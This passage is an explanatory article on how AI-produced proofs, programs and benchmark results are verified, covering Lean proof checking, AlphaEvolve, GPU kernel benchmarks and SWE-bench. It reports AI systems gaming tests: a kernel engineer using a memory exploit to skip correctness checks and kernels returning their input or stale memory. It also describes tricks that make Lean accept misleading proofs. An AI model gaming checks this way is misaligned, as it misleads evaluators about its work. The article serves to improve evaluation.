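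Most proofs are longer, and people usually write them with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "use induction". According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic produces a proof term, a full record of that piece of the argument in Lean's core language. Lean then passes the term to the kernel, a small program that only checks terms.

The kernel checks proofs much as a compiler for an ordinary programming language checks types. If a programmer declares that a function returns a number, the compiler can check that it doesn't return a piece of text. In Lean, a statement is a type, like "number" or "text", and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel checks the proof by checking that the object has that type. The check is the same whether the object came from a mathematician, a faulty tactic or a language model.

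The last step is to check the theorem's assumptions with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only three standard axioms. If it contains `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap, because people write `sorry` in place of a step they haven't proved yet. Any other axiom is an extra assumption. Rute (2025), writing on a Lean discussion forum, wouldn't rule out an extra axiom for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

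Until recently, people had to translate proofs into this form themselves. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. *FLT* (2026) reports that this was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise. The post appeared on Xena, the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a different proof of the theorem himself. To know that the theorem holds, someone still has to read its statement, which fits on one line, but not the 13 million lines of proof.

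### Statements that don't say what was meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Leaving out 4 itself, someone might write it like this:

`theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :`
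`  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0`

In words, for every even n from 6 upwards, there are primes p and q such that p + q − n is zero. On paper, that means p + q = n. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones, so any subtraction that would go below zero gives zero, and 6 − 20 is 0. The proof therefore takes three steps:

1. Choose 3 for both p and q.
2. Observe that 3 is prime.
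3. Observe that 6 − n is 0, because n is at least 6.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted a deliberately misleading statement of this kind to an online checker. All six of the checker's kernel checks accepted the proof, correctly, since the statement is true. Karazoupis then used exact arithmetic to test whether 3 + 3 equalled each of 999,998 even target numbers. It equalled only one of them, 6.

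A reader could have caught this by trying n = 20. Another warning sign is that the proof never uses the fact that n is even, so it would also apply to 11, which isn't the sum of two primes.

A misstatement can also make a true theorem unprovable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This kind of mistake does less damage than the Goldbach one, because nobody will be able to prove the statement and somebody will look for the reason, whereas people have little reason to recheck the Goldbach statement once it has a proof.

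Someone can also change what a statement's symbols mean while leaving the statement looking correct. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines "+" on natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The result passed the ordinary build, the axiom report, and a tool that rechecks stored proofs, and Lean still displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

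The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called Comparator for proofs that might contain tricks like this, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The evaluator writes the statement in a separate, trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, runs it through the kernel again and checks that it proves the statement in the trusted file. Rute's theorem would fail this check because "+" would mean addition in the trusted file. The Goldbach theorem would still pass if the evaluator had made the subtraction mistake in the trusted file.

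How hard a formal statement is to read depends on the definitions it uses. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has more than 100,000 definitions that human experts have checked, so a statement that uses only those can be short and easy to trust. When a statement needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, those definitions are the hard part. Buzzard describes a formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

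Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument is reasonable for some mistakes, because a wrong definition that removed one of the groups from the list would make the theorem false and so unprovable. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove, as the subtraction did with Goldbach.

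### A bug in the kernel

Even with the right statement, an evaluator has to trust the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but it had no gaps and Lean accepted it.

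de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. When the kernel handled certain nested data types, some of their parameters dropped out before it had checked them. By putting an invalid expression in one of those places, a user could get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", and from a false statement you can prove anything. Comparator was no protection, according to the release note The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because it relied on the same kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the report.

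Nobody is likely to trigger this bug by accident, because it takes code that sends a definition directly to the kernel and bypasses the part of Lean that would normally catch the invalid expression. More worryingly, the disproof also passed nanoda, a second, independently written kernel, by exploiting an unrelated bug in it.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, draws a pessimistic lesson about independent checkers in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case in which one has caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies, in effect, that the second kernel made the attack harder because it required two separate bugs. The nanoda bug had also been public and fixed for a week, so anyone with the latest version would have been safe. De Moura seems to be right about this case, though it was a near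 miss. Kumar couldn't rule out that the model had read the nanoda bug report.

Lean has since added four more kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, assuming the set theory behind the proof is also consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Con-leche therefore also has a Rust version, which is unlikely to be affected by the same compiler bug.

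### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, reports that the company warned that some of the results without Lean code could have issues.

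The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. Buzzard points out on Xena that none of the three had Lean code.

That alone is weak evidence for Lean. The three manuscripts shared one error, so they count as a single case, and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code either. The way the kernel works is a much better reason to think formal proofs avoid such errors. If a sign is wrong in a formal proof, a later step won't follow, and the kernel will reject that step.

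However, a paper's Lean code doesn't always prove its main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but which isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that.

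For the rest, the question is whether the formal statements match the written ones. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that they do. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers were still unchecked, although he had no reason to expect any to fail. Some of the checks are easy. One of the most important results in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake.

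A Lean proof can also be right when the written proof beside it is wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result doesn't correspond to the written one. The result says that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, meaning that they stop being well-behaved after a finite time. An AI system translating a proof into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, so if it meets a faulty step, it may prove the same theorem by a different route, and the kernel's acceptance then doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

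Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the paper, but someone who wants to understand why it's true, or reuse the paper's method elsewhere, also needs the written argument to be sound. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, so a perfect automatic translator is impossible. This is a worst-case result, like the one about deciding whether two database queries are equivalent, so we can't infer from it how often translators go wrong on ordinary papers.

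Lean's false rejections are easy to overlook. A correct manuscript may lack a Lean proof because its subject needs definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet, or because the formalisation is unfinished. An evaluator who counted only formally proved results would have failed more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts on the first day, when only three had a known error serious enough for OpenAI to withdraw them.

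### Programs with proofs

Lean can check proofs about programs as well as about numbers. A programmer or an AI system writes a function, a formal specification of what the function should do, and a proof that the function meets the specification for every input. For a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the specification could require that the result divides both numbers and that any other number that divides both also divides the result.

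Nobody can prove that the subtracting function meets this specification, because its result for 8 and 20 divides neither number. A proof has to cover all pairs of numbers, so nobody has to choose test inputs. Nobody has to work out the expected answers either, because the specification describes what makes an answer correct.

The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. If the function also accepts negative numbers, both 5 and −5 meet the requirements for 15 and −20, because every common divisor of the two inputs divides −5 as well as 5. So a function that returns −5 could have a valid proof even if the user wanted 5. To prevent this, somebody has to add the requirement that the result can't be negative.

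In 2025, AI systems struggled to write formally verified programs. VERINA, a benchmark that Ye, Yan and colleagues released that year, uses 189 programming tasks in Lean to test whether models can write a program, its specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 61% of the programs and 51% of the specifications right with one attempt each. It completed fewer than 4% of the proofs.

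Proofs soon became much less of an obstacle. In the March 2026 talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI system with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI system then proved it correct for every possible input. De Moura said nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

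"Correct" here means that the code meets its specification. An obvious requirement for a compression program is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. That rules out any loss of data, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets the requirement without compressing anything. The requirement also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles files that the compressor didn't produce, such as a damaged download or a file built by an attacker.

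*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports two bugs that a programmer found by fuzzing the verified zlib, which means running it on large numbers of random or malformed inputs. One bug allowed an attacker to make the program stop working, and the specification did not rule this out. The other was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct. The fuzzing found no errors in the code that the proofs covered.

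## Games and optimisation tasks with a measured score

Many tasks produce a numerical score, unlike a Lean proof, which is either valid or not. Huyen's example is a program that plays Tetris, which you can judge by the points it earns. The evaluator needs no reference solution, and a new system can score higher than any previous person or program. Because Tetris pieces arrive in random order, a fair comparison of two programs requires giving them the same sequences of pieces or averaging their scores over many games.

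### A chess game and a single move

The rules of chess determine whether a game is a win, a loss or a draw. Huyen points out that a single move is harder to judge. Its worth depends on everything both players do afterwards. Suppose White gives up a queen and checkmates Black nine moves later. Someone who counted the pieces right after the sacrifice would call it a blunder. If Black overlooked a defence, the sacrifice really was a blunder, even though White won.

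Every chess position has an exact value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Computers have worked out these values for positions with up to seven pieces, but fuller boards allow too many positions to do the same. An evaluator can therefore only estimate the value of most moves, for instance by having a strong program play the game out many times after each one. If White scores 58% after one move and 52% after another, the first is probably better, at least for players who play like that program.

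The result of one game is exact, but it is weak evidence of how well a program plays. If two equally good programs play 100 games without draws, there is more than a one-in-three chance that one of them will win at least 55. Over 1,000 games, one of them would almost never win 55% or more.

### How AlphaEvolve uses a score

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs, depends entirely on automatic scoring. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

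1. It picks a program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, and a Gemini model proposes edits.
3. It applies the edits and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
4. It stores the new program in the database with its scores.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that helps later. To save computing time, the user can put easy tests first, so that bad programs drop out early. When Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were worse on both problems they tried.

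A bad suggestion does little harm as long as the evaluation function gives it a low score, but writing a good function can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state. It compares this with ordinary science, where many details of an experiment emerge only once it is under way. Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are difficult to put into a formula, so AlphaEvolve lets users have a language model grade them. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks that require manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

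### A result that a computer can verify exactly

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, which works for real and complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using it on 2×2 blocks, and again inside each block, handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Researchers already had a procedure with 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. They also had methods with fewer than 49 for ordinary numbers, but none that worked on blocks as Strassen's does.

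The new procedure uses 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a weighted sum of those products. To check the procedure, a computer expands the products and finds the coefficient of every pair of entries, one from each matrix, in each entry of the answer. There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs and so 4,096 coefficients in total. Each must be exactly 1 if the pair belongs there and 0 if it doesn't. If all of them are correct, the procedure works for every pair of matrices, so nobody has to choose test inputs. Novikov and colleagues round the weights to whole or half numbers before checking, so a nearly correct procedure can't pass.

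This check proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but it doesn't rule out a method with 47. Fewer multiplications also don't always mean a shorter running time. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a later version that avoids complex numbers. It needs 204 other operations, such as additions, besides the 48 multiplications, or 252 in total. The school method needs only 112 for a single pair of small matrices: 64 multiplications and 48 additions. The new method becomes useful when the entries are themselves large blocks, because multiplying blocks takes much longer than adding them. Each time you apply it, you save one multiplication in 49 compared with Strassen's method. Five rounds, enough for 1,024×1,024 matrices, save about 10% of the multiplications.

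AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A computer can check such an arrangement by confirming that none of the spheres overlap.

### A result measured in operation

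Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A job needs some processor time and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor is free, that half goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a formula to rank the machines that could take a job, and found this one:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. A job that would use half of each gives −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On a machine where it would use 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The scheduler prefers the first machine, where the job leaves a usable balance of both.

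Nobody can prove that this formula is best, because how well it works depends on which jobs arrive. Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator using past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen. After Google introduced it across all its data centres, measurements matched the simulator's results and showed that the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the formula had been in use for over a year.

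Unlike the result of 48 multiplications, the 0.7% applies only to Google's machines and jobs, and it could change if the jobs do. Once every data centre uses the new formula, no machines are left on the old one for comparison, so somebody has to estimate how much the old formula would have wasted.

A score can depend heavily on which part of a task you measure. AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication program used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the program's running time fell by about 19%, so the program must have accounted for about a twentieth of total training time.

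### Speed and correctness in GPU kernels

The program that AlphaEvolve sped up is a kernel, a small program that runs one computation on a specialised chip (unrelated to the kernel in Lean). *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 250 tasks of writing kernels for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. In each task, the model receives code written with PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and has to write a faster replacement. The tasks cover 100 single operations, 100 sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks.

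The evaluator runs the original PyTorch code and the replacement on five random inputs and compares their outputs, then times both repeatedly. The benchmark's metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the replacement is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the original. If 80 of 100 replacements are correct, 30 of those are faster than the original and 5 are more than twice as fast, then fast_0 is 80%, fast_1 is 30% and fast_2 is 5%. In early 2025, even the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

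A test can't require a kernel's output to match the original's exactly, because computers round decimal numbers. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A fast kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so KernelBench accepted any output within 0.01 of the original. That tolerance was too loose for some tasks. If all the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero passes.

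*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, removed 45 tasks with this and similar flaws. One type of flawed task asked for the average of a list of shares that always add up to 1. That average depends only on the list's length, so a kernel can return it without reading the shares.

METR also found that the original scores understated what models could do. The best kernels from KernelBench's own tests gave an average speed-up of only 1.05 times. With a better agent and up to 300 attempts per task, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average of 1.81 times. METR counted the speed-up on a task as 1 if no attempt beat the original code, so its average could not fall below 1.

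### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses a method similar to AlphaEvolve's to evolve kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, although the median across the 250 KernelBench tasks was only 1.34 times. Outside analysts couldn't confirm the claimed speed-ups. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company then admitted the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologised and said it would revise its results.

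METR encountered a memory fault in its own tests that can let a kernel pass without computing anything. The evaluator first runs the original code, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel then allocates memory without clearing it, happens to get the same block, and returns it unchanged. The outputs match, and the kernel takes almost no time.

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times across all the tasks, but 1.49 times after they excluded those with loopholes. The difference shows how much a few flawed tasks can raise an average, as some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. These results don't directly correct the February figures, because the system had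 changed.

Such errors are more likely to matter when a system is searching for the fastest kernel. If it writes a thousand kernels and the check wrongly accepts one that does nothing, that one will probably be the fastest, and the system will keep it. A later section covers how models exploit such checks more generally.

### What stricter kernel tests require

Evaluators can rule out some results by calculating the shortest time the hardware allows. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, does this for multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100. The standard method takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the relevant number format, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time.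 Something is therefore wrong if a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds.

In the update, the Stanford lab also enlarged many tasks so that they run for 1 to 15 milliseconds, which makes the time needed to start a kernel negligible. That time is roughly the same whatever the kernel computes, so it matters more in short tasks. If starting takes 0.010 milliseconds and computing takes 0.003, a kernel that computes three times as fast reduces the total only from 0.013 to 0.011. *The FM Agent* (2025), which presents another system for writing kernels, increased the number of timed runs from 10 to 128 and tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. A tighter tolerance catches more wrong kernels, but if it is too tight it also rejects good ones that merely round differently.

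Test inputs need as much care as timing. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so a kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed by returning its input unchanged, with a speed-up of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues added three hidden versions of each input, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The kernel fails on the last version because it returns negative numbers where the correct output is zero.

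They also let the PyTorch baseline use a faster, slightly less precise mode for multiplying matrices, which recent Nvidia chips support and a PyTorch user can turn on with one line of code. The usual test left it off, so a kernel could look fast just by using it. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On sequences of operations, almost the whole drop came from the fairer baseline. The hidden inputs had a larger effect on single operations than on sequences, lowering the single-operation average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline changed.

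GPT-5.5 was the best of seven models in these May 2026 tests. Each model had five attempts per task but couldn't improve a kernel after seeing its speed, so an agent that could would probably do better. A check that measures only speed doesn't penalise memory use, but 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch, which could make even a fast kernel unusable on a chip with little free memory.

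Even with better tests, someone may have to read the code. The Stanford lab advises people to inspect any kernel with a very high score, because new loopholes appear after the lab closes old ones. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed Sakana's published kernels before comparing speeds. If the fastest kernel for a task had gamed the test or just called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

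### Forecasts checked against the weather

Some tasks have a clear result that arrives only later. If a system forecasts on Monday where a hurricane will be on Friday, an evaluator must wait until Friday to measure the distance between the forecast position and the storm's actual centre. The average distance over many forecasts is the system's score, and an evaluator can compare two systems fairly if they forecast the same storms at the same times.

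Such a score is hard to dispute because a forecast doesn't affect where the storm goes, and nobody knows the answer in advance. But a season has a limited number of storms, so a small lead for one system could be due to chance. Average distance also doesn't fully reflect what matters to people in a storm's path, because an error of 50 kilometres may decide whether a city needs to evacuate but hardly matters far out at sea.

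### Did the system cause the result?

A company can easily count its sales, but it is harder to know why they rose. Huyen points out that when sales go up after a company introduces a recommender system, the cause may be a promotional campaign or a new product. Energy savings are also hard to attribute. A meter shows how much energy a data centre used, but the saving is the difference between that and what it would have used with the old schedule. Mild weather or a lighter workload could also lower the reading.

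Huyen recommends an A/B test, in which the company shows the recommendations to a randomly chosen group of visitors and withholds them from the rest during the same period. The campaign affects both groups, and random assignment makes them similar on average in every other way, so the difference in their sales is an estimate of the recommender's effect.

Suppose 5.0% of visitors bought something before a recommender was launched and 6.0% do afterwards. From a before-and-after comparison, the recommender appears to have raised the purchase rate by one percentage point. But if, in an A/B test, 6.0% of visitors with recommendations buy something and 5.8% of those without them do too, the estimated effect is 0.2 points, and the rest of the increase came from something else.

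Even that 0.2-point difference could be due to chance. With 10,000 visitors in each group, the margin of error is about 0.65 points either way, so the recommender might have no effect or even reduce sales. With a million in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.07 points, and the company can be fairly confident that the recommender helps.

Random assignment works less well when one group's treatment affects the other. If recommendations lead some visitors to buy the last items in stock, other visitors can't buy them, and the difference between the groups overstates the total gain. The test also measures only what the company counts. Purchases that customers later return would look like a success if the test ended before the returns. An A/B test can show that the recommender raised sales overall, but not which recommendation persuaded a particular customer, who might have bought the product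 anyway.

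## Bug fixes in real software, checked by the project's own tests

Professional programmers mostly change existing software. An evaluator can grade an AI system's changes with the project's own tests, without writing new ones or working out the expected results. But the project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can be right and still fail them, or be wrong and pass.

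### How SWE-bench builds a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature describes it in an issue. To resolve it, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project's code and often to its tests. If the maintainers accept the changes, they merge them into the project.

SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the tests. It then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

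In each task, the AI system gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the system never sees:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. They check that the patch solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the original fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

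The patch counts as correct only if every test in both sets passes. In one task, the kernS function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test runs the function on that input and checks the result. Any patch that makes the function return the right answer passes this test, regardless of how the programmer wrote it.

The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the original fixes change an average of 33 lines. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files to show it. It solved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files changed in the original fix.

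### SWE-bench Verified

Some of the tasks were close to impossible for any system. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported bug is that a function ignores its "copy" setting. An obvious fix is to make the setting work, but the maintainers decided to retire it. The test checks for a warning in the exact words they agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the AI system can't see.

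OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

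GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, compared with 16% on the original. The new benchmark has a larger share of easy tasks, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because scores also rose among tasks that the developers had rated as equally difficult.

The developers had no separate rating for tests that were too easy to pass and could only mention the problem in a comment. The review was therefore better suited to finding tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept wrong ones.

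### Narrow and wide tests

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the audited tasks to be flawed.

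| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on details of the original fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One task with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue is a request for pyreverse to show type hints, which are notes in the code that give a value's type, such as "a: str" for text. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, and the test file imports it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. If an AI system writes the same code but gives the function a different name, the test file stops with an import error before testing any diagrams.

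A SymPy task shows what can go wrong with wide tests. The function nthroot_mod takes numbers *a*, *n* and *p*, and finds every *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, if *a* = 289 (17 × 17), *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, then 0 is an answer because 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0.

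The original pull request also fixed two other issues and extended the function to values of *p* that aren't prime. Its tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only the one about zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for their difficulty, and faulty tests can make a task difficult. In the audit, OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500. Some of the other 362 may also have flaws, but their tests probably don't reject many correct patches, since o3 passed them consistently.

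Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated a lower figure, 5% to 10% of the benchmark, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the public ranking had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion holds for the rest of the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. Including tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

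Their method assumes that a task is sound if most of the systems solved it, but a system can pass a flawed task by guessing or remembering what the tests require. OpenAI's figure of 16% is also based on more tasks and more reviewers, so it is probably closer to the truth.

Some tasks also fail for technical reasons, such as a test that needs internet access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on Epoch's computers, and notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500. Leaving out tasks can make scores hard to compare. A system that solves 360 tasks scores 75.5% out of 477 but 72% out of 500.

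### Fixes that the models had already seen

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's audit had identified as almost impossible. One involved Django, a popular framework for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. It had evidently learned about the change from Django's public release notes or code during training.

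This kind of exposure is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public projects. To find out how widespread it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced the original change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment that another fix had removed.

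A fix that the system remembers repairs the bug as well as a new one, so it should pass the project's tests. But a score that includes remembered fixes is a misleading predictor of how the system will handle bugs it hasn't seen, such as those in a company's private code.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity contributes to the scores. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. For example, they renamed Django's QuerySet to LedgerSuite throughout the project. They also reworded the issues, reordered the functions and rewrote some of the code near each bug. The four models they tested scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised versions.

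To check whether the disguise had just made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to tasks newer than the models. Scores on those tasks did not fall, which is good evidence that familiarity had raised the original scores. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from remembering particular fixes and how much came from knowing the projects well, which helps human programmers too.

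The researchers also revealed each issue to the models piece by piece and had people judge whether the answers contained details that weren't in the prompt. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django could sometimes guess. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled lines from the fix or details of the tests, which are much harder to guess.

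### Wrong patches that pass

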